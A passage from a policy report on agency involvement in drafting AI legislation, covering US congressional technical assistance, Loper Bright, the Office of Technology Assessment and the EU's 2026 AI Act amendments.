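State records can show agency involvement more clearly because some name the body that requested a bill. Mary Kroeger used this information to track bills in eleven state legislatures for *Bureaucrats as Lawmakers* (2020). Agencies had requested 9% of the bills introduced and 21% of those enacted.

These shares imply that agency bills were about 2.7 times as likely to pass as other bills. If a legislature enacted a fifth of all its bills, for example, 47% of agency bills and 17% of the rest would become law. Part of the gap could come from differences between the eleven states, if agencies request more bills in states where most bills pass. Agencies may also request many routine corrections that nobody opposes. Their bills also have well-placed sponsors, as Kroeger found that legislators introduce more of them when they chair a committee or belong to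 the majority. A high pass rate therefore does not show that agencies win arguments over contested provisions.

Kroeger also found that legislatures with fewer resources rely more on agency bills. This complicates the state Medicaid study, which treated longer statutes as a sign that legislators were restricting agencies. If an agency wrote some of the extra words, a long statute may partly describe what the agency already wanted to do.

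Outsiders other than agencies also write bills. *Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger 2022) found that outside sponsors were behind 40% of bills and more than 60% of laws in California. Kroeger's later book, *Ghostwriting Legislation* (2026), argues that there may be a democratic defect when elected officials must rely heavily on outsiders to write good bills. Federal agencies also take part in state lawmaking by drafting model laws, commenting on pending bills and quietly advising governors' offices (Zimmerman, *Ghostwriting Federalism*).

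### Preventing mistakes or protecting power

On the favourable reading, technical assistance helps Congress avoid bad law with little effort. Officials told Walker that staffers often propose bills that duplicate existing statutes or accidentally conflict with them. An agency can catch these problems in an afternoon, whereas Congress might need years to correct an enacted law. Agencies help even with bills they dislike because they will have to carry out any that pass.

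Other remarks in the same interviews suggest a less favourable reading. Many officials said that a main aim of their advice was to preserve the current statute and their own authority under it. Several mentioned keeping "flexibility", and a few recommended broad drafting for that purpose. None admitted to making a text as ambiguous as possible. But an agency that expects to interpret a law has a reason to prefer wording that leaves it more choices, and neither the public nor most members of Congress can see when it has asked for such wording. In the simple model, a legislature can discount an agency's advice because it knows which way the agency leans, but here it may not know that the agency gave any advice.

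The hypothetical redline fits both readings. Letting the agency define "serious" could spare Congress from enacting a definition that new AI systems would soon make obsolete, but it would also give the agency control over how many incidents developers must report.

In *Contextualizing Shadow Conversations*, Brudney (2017) doubts that agencies have as much influence as they think. He worked for the Senate's labour subcommittee from 1985 to 1992, mostly as its chief counsel, and had a leading role in drafting or negotiating seven major bills, five of which became law. As far as he knew, none of the seven received technical assistance from an agency. He worked for Democrats while Republicans held the presidency, and in his experience staff rarely asked for help across party lines.

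Brudney also questions what it means for Congress to "accept" an agency's comments. A staffer who takes nine small corrections but rejects the one important change could count as having accepted the agency's comments. Congress also has its own reasons for vague wording. Drafters may want to cover events they cannot foresee, hold a coalition together or finish on time, so an agency's presence during drafting does not show that it caused the ambiguity.

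Brudney acknowledges that labour law is unusually partisan. He contrasts it with tax, where the committees have traditionally drafted on a bipartisan basis and in close consultation with the Treasury. His experience is more than thirty years old, and he allows that agencies may have advised his Republican counterparts on one or two of the bills. Still, it shows that Walker's findings may not hold for every committee. An agency's role in drafting an AI bill depends largely on whether the bill resembles tax or labour law, and one bill can contain both kinds of provision. Staff from both parties might welcome an agency's help with a compute threshold but not with a right to sue developers.

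ACUS mostly accepted the favourable reading. In December 2015 it recommended that Congress ask for assistance early and that agencies try to provide it whenever asked, though it allowed that an administration policy might sometimes make this inappropriate. It advised agencies to write down their procedures and to keep the people who deal with Congress separate from the lawyers who draft, and urged them, where feasible, to send staffers a copy of the existing law with the bill's changes marked. ACUS did not recommend that agencies publish their advice. Walker and Brudney both oppose requiring OMB to clear the advice, because staffers might then stop asking for it.

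Researchers could test whether technical clauses in AI bills change more than fines do by comparing each bill's text at introduction, after committee and at enactment. They would need a baseline, since most major federal bills change considerably before they become law, as Brudney notes. Walker, Shobe, Kroeger and the Niskanen team studied legislation in general, and none measured how AI bills change between introduction and enactment.

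### What Loper Bright changed

For forty years, an agency that helped write an unclear law could expect a large say in what it meant. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron Framework* (2024) explains that under the Chevron doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in 1984, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Court ended this rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about a fisheries agency that had relied on a 1976 statute to make fishing boats pay for the federal observers they carried.

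Courts must now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, though they can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, stress that the Court left room for discretion that Congress has actually delegated. When a statute does this, a court reviews whether the agency stayed within the limits of its discretion and reasoned properly.

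The wording that staffers and agencies settle on during drafting therefore matters more. If an AI law requires reports of "serious incidents" without defining the term, a court will decide what it covers. Before 2024, the court would have had to accept any reasonable definition from the agency. If the law instead requires reports of "serious incidents, as defined by the agency", the agency still chooses the definition, within any limits Congress has set.

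Walker had proposed much the same change in 2017. He wanted technical assistance to stay confidential, and he thought agencies would have less reason to seek self-serving wording if courts stopped deferring to them. The ruling makes vague text less useful to an agency but an express grant of power more valuable, so an agency now has a stronger reason to ask for the few extra words that grant it. Legislators should at least find an express grant easier to notice than an ambiguity.

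The *Loper Bright* ruling does not itself require Congress to change how it writes laws. Barczewski (2024), in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, suggests that Congress could respond with more specific statutes or more express delegations. Schmitt (2025), a Republican senator, favors the first option in *The Post-Chevron Working Group Report*. He wants Congress to write detailed laws itself instead of relying on officials, and he also wants to cut funding for the federal bureaucracy. These aims conflict in technical fields, because the staff who lose their jobs may be the ones who help Congress write precisely. Chafetz (2024), a law professor who testified to a House committee, argued that the ruling mainly shifts power from Congress and the agencies to the courts. He supported better drafting and more capacity in Congress but did not think they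 would be enough.

Two years after the ruling, no chamber, committee or drafting office in Congress had changed how it writes delegations, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026). The article proposes a standard clause that would state what an agency must regulate, set a deadline and end the power after ten years unless Congress renews it. Committees would also list every rule they understood a bill to authorise. Members would then know about a delegation before they voted, though not who had suggested it.

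*Loper Bright* concerns federal courts and federal statutes. How far a court must accept a state agency's reading of a state AI law depends on that state's rules.

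## Legislators' own staff and technical offices

A congressional staffer who receives an agency's proposed edits to an AI bill needs someone outside the agency to judge whether the changes are sound. Within Congress, the staffer can ask committee colleagues, two research bodies that work for the legislature, or a fellow paid by an outside organisation. Congress also had an office that studied only technology until 1995, and five House members introduced a bill in October 2026 to bring it back.

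### Committee and personal staff

House of Representatives staff grew by less than 5% between 1977 and 2023, from 8,831 to 9,247 (Petersen 2023, *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*). Over the same period, staff moved from the committees, which do most of the detailed work on bills, to members' personal offices. Committee staff fell from more than 2,000 in 1978 to 1,170 in 2023, while the number working for party leaders grew by roughly 300%, as Saksa reported in Roll Call.

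In 2018 Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit that reviews how government works, to study Congress's need for technical advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, updated in 2020, summarises the results. NAPA found that committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and by more on some committees that deal with science. The number of hearings, where members and staff learn about a subject, had fallen by 63% between the 1979–80 and 2015–16 Congresses. Members' personal offices have not filled the gap, because their budgets are fixed and the growing volume of messages from constituents leaves fewer staff free for policy.

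The House has 1,170 committee staff to cover every subject from farm subsidies to defence. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), which argues for more congressional staff, reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 360 people. Many of those lobbyists work on tax or antitrust rather than AI, but the companies can still easily assign several people to a bill that a single committee staffer handles.

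After the *Loper Bright* ruling, a House committee asked experts how Congress should respond. Conservative and liberal witnesses all recommended more staff, Saksa reported.

### The two research agencies

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers questions from members and staff on any subject before Congress, so it is the obvious place to ask whether an AI bill duplicates an existing statute. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) mainly audits federal programmes, but it has also assessed technologies since 2002. In 2019 it brought this work together in its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team. The team's products include assessments of important technologies with policy options, and reviews of federal science programmes, according to GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)*. GAO has also reviewed draft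 legislation for committees, so it is one of the few bodies that could check an agency's drafting advice.

STAA started with 49 staff and planned to grow to as many as 140 if Congress asked for enough work. GAO published only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, and Congress was partly responsible for the low number. In 2004 a Senate committee limited GAO to assessments that the leaders of both chambers supported, and the House rejected a proposal to give it $30 million for a technology centre.

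GAO is now shrinking. In 2025 House members tried and failed to cut its funding nearly in half, as ArcaMax reported. The Center for Study of Responsive Law, an advocacy group, wrote in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need for Office* that 2,200 jobs were at risk and that the technology assessments could have ended. For fiscal year 2027 GAO has requested $860 million, 5.9% more than the year before. That would still support only 3,210 full-time posts, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. A GAO spokesperson told FedScoop that the workforce changes had "a strong impact".

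STAA also has no statute of its own. It rests on instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills, so a future Congress or head of GAO could wind it down without changing any law. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill that the commission was seeking sponsors for in July, would make the team permanent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* asks for a separate budget line and a guarantee of research independence. Both proposals would help protect the team's work when GAO has to cut activities.

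### Fellows with outside salaries

Congress also brings in experts through fellowships. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to work in congressional offices since 1973, and a newer programme, TechCongress, places technologists there. Outside donors pay for most of these fellowships, so an office that cannot match technology companies' salaries can still have an engineer on its staff for a year. A fellow who has trained models can tell an office in an afternoon whether a compute threshold would cover ten developers or none.

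The objection to donor-funded fellowships is that donors have interests in the bills that fellows work on. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Congress and in agencies, drew much of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. It also reported that AAAS had set up a group of AI fellows with support from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Critics of strict regulation attacked Horizon's funding, while critics of the industry attacked the AAAS arrangement.

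A funder can have influence without giving a fellow instructions, because it can choose which applicants to support and because fellows may want to work for it or its allies later. Those who accept the money can reply that the office's permanent staff and the elected member still decide what goes into a bill, and that the realistic alternative is often no technical adviser at all. Outsiders can hardly test either argument, because a fellow's advice is as confidential as an agency's redline. Offices could reduce the risk by publishing who pays each fellow and taking fellows from programmes whose funders disagree with one another.

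Advocacy groups also offer free expertise. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington policy group, gives lawmakers technical help and ready-made proposals. In *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn of FAS writes that AI's speed and scale are "a bit much" for the group's small team. She calls fellowships a good start but is much more wary of the draft bills that AI companies' lobbyists are circulating.

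### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s Congress had the same difficulty with space and nuclear programmes that it now has with AI. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Representative Charles Mosher said in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". That year Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early indications of technology's good and bad effects.

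A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment and appointed its director, who sat on the board without a vote. A committee chair could request a study independently or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board. An advisory council consisted mostly of outside experts. Panels for each study included people who disagreed, and the final reports described the options and their likely effects without recommending one.

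OTA could also get information from the agencies it was meant to check. The 1972 act requires executive agencies to give OTA information and technical assistance on request, and lets OTA's board subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a budget of $2 million in fiscal 1974, or $8.6 million in 2019 dollars. Its budget peaked in fiscal 1992 at $35.1 million in 2019 dollars, more than three times the $10 million a year that the federal AI testing centre receives. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 for the office's last decade, and OTA hired contractors for many of its studies. It produced about 750 documents, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings.

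The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began badly, according to Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists article based partly on OTA's archives. Board members had their own aides working inside the office, and a newspaper columnist accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over. By 1977 the first director had resigned and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of party disputes.

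A 1984 OTA paper on missile defence tested this independence. President Reagan wanted a shield against ballistic missiles, but the paper cast doubt on the technology, and the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw it. Gibbons had three analysts review the paper, and they advised him to stand by it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls but called this study politically biased and noted that the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. Former Representative Rush Holt later said that OTA had simply concluded the technology would not work as claimed. Whether or not the paper was biased, Congress had an assessment that the executive branch could not edit or suppress.

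### Why it closed

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink government, starting with Congress. In 1995 they ended OTA's funding. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, conceded that OTA had done a good job but said that CRS, GAO and the National Academies (the country's main scientific advisory bodies) could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO consisted of auditors and accountants and that CRS was busy with members' requests. The House considered moving the work to CRS, but a Senate committee objected that this would damage CRS.

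People still disagree about the underlying reason Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Moran blames Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, and a conservative movement hostile to independent expertise. Goldman blames low demand, because too few members ever used the office. She draws on work by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who found that advice affects decisions only when people see it as relevant to the choice in front of them, technically credible, and fair. In her view, OTA became credible and fair but never relevant enough.

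OTA's design explains some of that. Most members could not request a study, and a member of the minority had to go through a chair from the other party. Studies could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that reports often arrived well after Congress had decided. OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities, which the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* describes as a bid for more autonomy from the committees.

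Events after 1995 also suggest that demand was weak. Congress at first used the National Academies more, but this use soon fell back to its earlier level. But Congress's limits on GAO's assessments make it hard to tell a lack of interest from a lack of supply. When a House member asked why NAPA had not recommended reviving OTA, Michael McCord, a member of the NAPA panel, said that Congress had chosen not to do so for 25 years. He doubted that support would last.

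NAPA thought Congress was partly short of what it called absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use the advice it already receives. A good report on AI evaluations doesn't help a committee if nobody on its staff has time to read it. NAPA therefore recommended a congressional science adviser who would help committees hire technical staff, along with stronger teams at CRS and GAO. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), another draft bill from July, would create such an adviser to direct offices' questions to the right experts and do extra research when nobody else could. This would be cheaper than a new agency, but it would depend on CRS and GAO having enough experts to answer the questions.

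### The Congressional Office of Technology bill

On 29 October 2026 Representatives Mark Takano, Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, all Democrats, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, H.R. 10946. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the bill would revive OTA under a new name and require it to answer questions within two weeks. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups could work there for up to a year, and the office would coordinate with CRS and GAO to avoid repeating their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* says it would also carry out longer assessments. In the sponsors' announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer,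 Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Beyer, 2026), Takano promised members "informed and unbiased feedback on legislation".

A detailed picture of how such an office might work comes from the bill's predecessor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023). Several of its provisions answer the complaint about demand:

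- Any member could request an assessment, and the office would try to carry out equal numbers for each party.
- Staff could brief members and help them with the wording of bills without waiting for the board's approval.
- The board would hold a yearly meeting where members could propose subjects, and report to the spending committees how many requests it had received.

The drafting help matters most for AI law. Agencies can take months to answer a request for technical assistance, and they have an interest in protecting their own authority. An office inside Congress could answer sooner and point out wording in an agency's proposed edits that would widen the agency's discretion.

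Goldman, however, cites the Harvard group's finding that efforts to make advice more relevant, credible or fair usually weaken one of the other two qualities. An answer that takes two weeks and skips the board will contain more mistakes than one that takes 18 months and goes through peer review, and one bad answer on a contested AI bill could revive the accusations of bias.

The office would also have trouble getting evidence. The 1972 act forbids it to run laboratories or test facilities, and the 2023 bill would have kept that ban, so it would need test results from developers, private evaluators such as METR, or the federal testing centre. The centre would have to share its information because the act covers all executive agencies, but developers and private evaluators would have to do so only if the board voted to subpoena them.

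The bill sets no budget. Supporters most recently requested $6 million, which is less than OTA received in its first year after adjusting for inflation. The House approved that sum in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. Martin (2019) reported in *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Revive, Improve Office of Technology Assessment* that a bipartisan bill that year had sponsors in both chambers. The 2023 bill had eleven sponsors, all Democrats, and stalled in the House Administration Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB5055* (2023). Sponsors introduced the new bill with about two months left to pass it. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it.

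Congress could also reopen OTA without a new law by funding it and appointing a board, because it never repealed the 1972 act. The office would then keep its restrictive rules on who may request a study. People have disagreed for years about the remedy, although the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* observed broad agreement that Congress lacks technical expertise.

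### Whether capacity changes what legislatures do

The state Medicaid study found that legislatures wrote more detailed laws under divided government only when they had enough resources. Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower found a similar pattern in Congress. In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), they examined executive orders from 1905 to 2013. They treated the years before the mid-1940s, when Congress had few professional staff, as a period of low capacity and the years after as one of high capacity. When the other party controlled Congress, presidents issued more executive orders in the early period but fewer in the later one, which suggests that a better-equipped Congress could deter a president from acting alone.

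This design relies on a single change over time, so some effects attributed to better staffing may come from the Second World War and the growth of federal agencies, which altered relations between presidents and Congress in the same years. The study also counts executive orders, so it cannot show whether Congress wrote better laws.

In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You studied where Congress gets outside information, using data on 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018 and their 755,540 witnesses. The amount of analytical information varied by type of witness, and partisan considerations affected both how much committees relied on outsiders and which ones they invited. Five witnesses at an AI hearing may therefore tell members mostly what the chair hoped they would hear. Staff who can find their own witnesses, or question the ones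 they get, would reduce that problem.

Field experiments come closer to showing whether information changes decisions. Adam Zelizer randomly assigned members of an American state legislature to receive policy briefings on particular bills, and reported in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) that the briefings affected which bills they co-sponsored. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, which are cheap and effective, made their municipality 10 percentage points more likely to adopt them. In a separate experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations.

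That last result counts against the idea that politicians do not want expert advice. But it may not carry over to AI legislation, because mayors can act on a finding themselves while legislators need a majority, and few people feel strongly about reminder letters. Members who have already promised to support or oppose an AI liability clause are less likely to change their minds after a briefing than members who have never taken a position on a compute threshold.

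### Parliamentary offices in Europe

European parliaments have kept technology offices for decades, each with its own way of staying close to members while remaining independent. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, has a board of MPs, peers and outside experts. It specialises in short peer-reviewed briefings, some written by doctoral students on paid placements, and so avoids the long delays that damaged the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In January 2025 it published two briefings on AI in mental healthcare, one of them on ethics and regulation.

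The German Bundestag contracts out its technology assessment. Researchers at what is now the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have run its Office of Technology Assessment since 1990, and the parliament's research committee oversees the programme. Answering to a research institute protects the staff from the kind of board politics that the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had in its first years. They can also work quickly. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the office published a study of the system and its likely uses in education and research.

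The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology is made up of MEPs and commissions many of its studies from outside researchers. Parliamentary committees nominate most of the panel's members, so the MEPs who choose a study's subject often also sit on the committees that amend the relevant law.

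## The European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act

In most fields, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws. The Commission, which includes the AI Office, applies much of the AI Act and also wrote the first draft of its revision, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it proposed on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament, whose members voters elect, and the Council of the EU, which represents the 27 national governments, then amended the draft and had to agree on one text. The revision became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

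The main change postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems, whose suppliers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Systems can be high-risk because companies or authorities use them for sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending or policing, or because they affect the safety of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under the 2024 Act, the duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and a year later for regulated products.

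### Eight months from proposal to law

The Commission published the AI bill together with a separate bill on data law. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, A&O Shearman expected the data bill to follow a standard timetable. The AI bill had to move faster, because the first duties for high-risk AI systems would start in August 2026 unless legislators changed the date before then.

In the Council, national officials received a second compromise text on 18 February 2026 and had eight days to comment. Twenty-one governments replied, and their answers appear in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Germany called its views preliminary because it was still examining the proposal. One paragraph of the preamble justified the amendments by "certain implementation challenges". Estonia asked the drafters to name these challenges, because the passage was hard to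 understand for anyone who had not worked on implementing the Act. The paragraph stayed in the final law without a list of the challenges, although the one before it mentions late standards and slow national authorities.

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March and Parliament followed on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The two then negotiated in trilogues, closed meetings that the Commission also attends. Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* reported that by 15 April they had agreed mainly on technical details. A second trilogue failed, but the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said she was "very confident" about the next one, according to Agence Europe's *AI omnibus*. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, six weeks after Parliament adopted its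 position. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and both signed the law on 8 July.

Outsiders can follow much of the bargaining because vbw, a Bavarian business association, has posted the negotiators' working table on its website. The table, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 May and sets out the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the draft agreement in four columns. It shows which wording each institution wanted but rarely gives the reasons.

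### Late standards and the start dates

A company may meet the AI Act's requirements in its own way, but many would rather follow a harmonised standard, a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. The two bodies had not finished when the Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025.

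The Commission wanted the duties to start once enough support for companies was available, in the form of harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) or Commission guidelines. Once the Commission decided that the support was ready, the duties would start six months later for sensitive uses and twelve months later for regulated products. Without such a decision, they would start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

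Parliament and the Council each removed the Commission's decision from the proposal before negotiating with each other, and both made the Commission's latest start dates the fixed ones. The duties therefore start 16 months later than originally planned for sensitive uses and 12 months later for regulated products, whether or not the standards are ready.

The proposal resembled the simple model's delegation with a ceiling, since the Commission could choose any start date up to a limit. Its decision would have changed the start date only if it came before 2 June 2027 for sensitive uses, or before 2 August 2027 for products. A decision on 1 January 2027, for example, would have started the duties on 1 July 2027 for sensitive uses and 1 January 2028 for products, five and seven months earlier than under the final law. The final law fixes the dates and so rules out an earlier start, which makes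 it slightly more lenient to companies on this point than the Commission's text.

Governments had a practical reason for accepting this. Ireland told the Council that fixed extensions were essential for legal certainty, and Denmark also supported definitive deadlines. Companies have to hire staff and redesign products well before a duty applies, and six months' notice gives them little time. The simple model ignores the value of knowing a date in advance, so it overstates how useful the Commission's flexibility was.

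The flexibility was also less useful than it seems. Commission guidelines counted as support, so the Commission would have been judging whether its own work was ready. It had also just asked for a delay, so legislators had little reason to expect it to end the delay early.

Several bodies each knew part of what was running late. The CEN and CENELEC committee, the national standards bodies that vote on its drafts and the companies whose engineers help write them knew how far along each standard was. The Commission knew when its own guidance would be ready. National governments knew whether they had set up the authorities that the Act requires, and some had not. Germany had suggested giving governments more time to decide on their supervisory structures, and Ireland asked the Council to consider this. The preamble to the final law lists late guidance and late national authorities alongside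 late standards as reasons for the delay. The institutions that wrote and approved the delay were therefore responsible for part of the lateness used to justify it.

Legislators could check some of this themselves. Anyone can check whether the Official Journal has published a reference to a standard, and a government can ask its national standards body how the drafts are progressing. Parliament has no standards body, but its committees can question CEN and CENELEC, and its research service can make enquiries.

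The Commission's further claim that starting on time would have raised costs too much is much harder to check. Companies can comply without harmonised standards, but they must then work out for themselves what the law requires and prove that they have done it. Only the companies know how much more this costs, and they gain from a high estimate.

The result is consistent with these differences in what legislators could verify. They accepted a delay whose main cause they could verify, and they did not let the Commission decide later whether support was adequate, which would have been hard for them to verify. But they adopted the Commission's two dates unchanged. They could confirm that the standards were late, but they could not tell from this whether companies needed 16 months or 10.

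The law does little to ensure that the Commission provides the support on time. Denmark wanted relevant guidance to be available at least six months before the duties apply, but the preamble only asks the Commission to have its support measures ready "in due time". The binding text sets dates for a few documents, including guidance on how suppliers should monitor their systems after sale. That guidance is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the duties on sensitive uses begin.

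### What happened to ten provisions

The table groups ten provisions by outcome and compares the 2024 Act with the final law. The Commission asked for some of the changes, and others first appeared in Parliament or the Council.

| Outcome | Provision | Commission's proposal | Parliament and Council | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed | Start of high-risk duties | Start when the Commission decides that support is ready, with last dates in 2027 and 2028 | Both removed the decision and fixed the last dates | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
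| Narrowed | Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Replace companies' duty with encouragement from governments and the Commission | Parliament kept a weaker duty on companies; the Council broadly followed the Commission | Companies must support staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any level |
| Narrowed | Registration of systems that suppliers consider exempt | End registration | Parliament rejected this | Registration stays, with two fewer items to report |
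| Narrowed | Watermarking by AI systems already on the market | Six months' grace from August 2026 | Parliament three months, Council six | Four months, until 2 December 2026 |
| Handed to an agency | Overlap between the AI Act and product laws | No change to the duties | Parliament wanted to move all the main product laws out of the full AI Act regime; the Council wanted guidance | The Commission specifies which duties may be limited where a product law protects people equally well |
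| Handed to an agency | AI in machinery | No change | Parliament's move would have included machinery | Machinery leaves the full regime, and the Commission writes AI requirements into machinery law |
| Deleted | Commission's duty to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans | Replace it with guidance | Parliament added a template and a deadline | Guidance with a voluntary template |
| Added | Exclusive supervision by the AI Office | Exclusive power over some systems | Both added exceptions | Exclusive power, with more exceptions and detailed procedures |
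| Added | Bans on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | Parliament banned sexual deepfakes; the Council banned both | Both bans, from 2 December 2026 |
| Added | Wider permission to use sensitive data in bias checks | Allow it for all AI systems where "necessary" | Both made the test stricter | Allowed for all AI systems where "strictly necessary" |

The revision leaves the Act's duties on general-purpose models almost unchanged. It does not amend Articles 51 to 55, which set the compute threshold for the most capable models and require their developers to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can already change the threshold through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block, so legislators had less reason to change it themselves. The revision affects frontier models mainly through the AI Office's new powers and the new bans.

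### Where legislators reversed the Commission

Under the 2024 Act, companies that supply or use AI systems had to make sure their staff knew enough about AI. The Commission argued that one rule did not suit every company and that data showed a burden on smaller firms, though neither the preamble to its proposal nor the preamble to the final text gives figures. Estonia opposed moving the duty to governments because it considered AI skills necessary for competitiveness and thought public bodies could support companies instead. The final text is close to Estonia's position, though Parliament had also asked for a duty on companies.

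The AI literacy row of the working table contains the note "Commission to suggest drafting". The negotiators apparently asked the Commission for wording, much as congressional staffers ask an agency for technical assistance. The agreed text kept the duty on companies that the Commission had wanted to remove. The public can at least see this note, whereas the equivalent American exchange would normally be confidential.

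Registration shows how companies use an exemption from the high-risk duties. A supplier can claim the exemption by deciding that its system, though used for a sensitive purpose, does not pose a significant risk. The 2024 Act requires the supplier to record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop registration and keep the record, which national authorities could ask to see. Without registration, an authority would not know which records to ask for, and nobody outside the companies could count the exemptions.

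The final law keeps the database but drops the short summary of why each system is not high-risk and the list of countries where it is available. Legislators will be able to see how many suppliers claim the exemption and on which legal ground, but they will learn little from the database about whether the claims are sound, because an authority has to request the full assessment to find that out.

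One change concerns sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or religion. A company checking whether its hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally forbids it to use. The 2024 Act made an exception for suppliers of high-risk systems where strictly necessary. The Commission's draft extended the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations using them, and dropped the word "strictly".

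The EU's two data protection advisory bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, before Parliament or the Council had settled its position. They recommended keeping the strict test and the registration duty, and the final law keeps both. Expert information is a more plausible explanation here than for most changes in the revision, because independent specialists published their reasons before the amendments were made. However, both rules already existed, and legislators who had negotiated them two years earlier may have wanted to keep them anyway.

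The watermarking date, by contrast, looks like ordinary bargaining. The 2024 Act requires systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output so that machines can detect it as artificial. The Commission and the Council wanted to give existing systems six more months, Parliament wanted three, and they settled on four. In the preamble, legislators wrote that suppliers needed reasonable time to adapt, but gave no technical reason why four months was enough. The new bans took effect on the same date, 2 December 2026.

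### Bans that did not come from the Commission

The Commission had not proposed any new prohibitions. In early 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale, Spain proposed a ban in the Council, and Parliament included one in its own position. Legislators could see this harm in the news and did not need an agency to tell them about it.

The working table shows that Parliament and the Council each had their own version of the ban, although PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* describes it as a Council provision that Parliament accepted. Parliament's version covered realistic sexual images and videos of identifiable people without their consent. The Council's version also covered audio and added child sexual abuse material, and the final law follows the structure of the Council's version.

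The bans raised a harder technical question than the dates did. Many ordinary image generators can produce prohibited images if someone gets around their safeguards. The Council's draft applied to any system "capable of" producing them, unless it had "effective" safeguards that reliably prevented this and corrected misuse. Parliament exempted suppliers that had put effective safety measures in place. In the final law, suppliers break the ban in two situations:

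- They market a system whose purpose is to make this material.
- They market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it without significant modification, and they have not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent and correct this.

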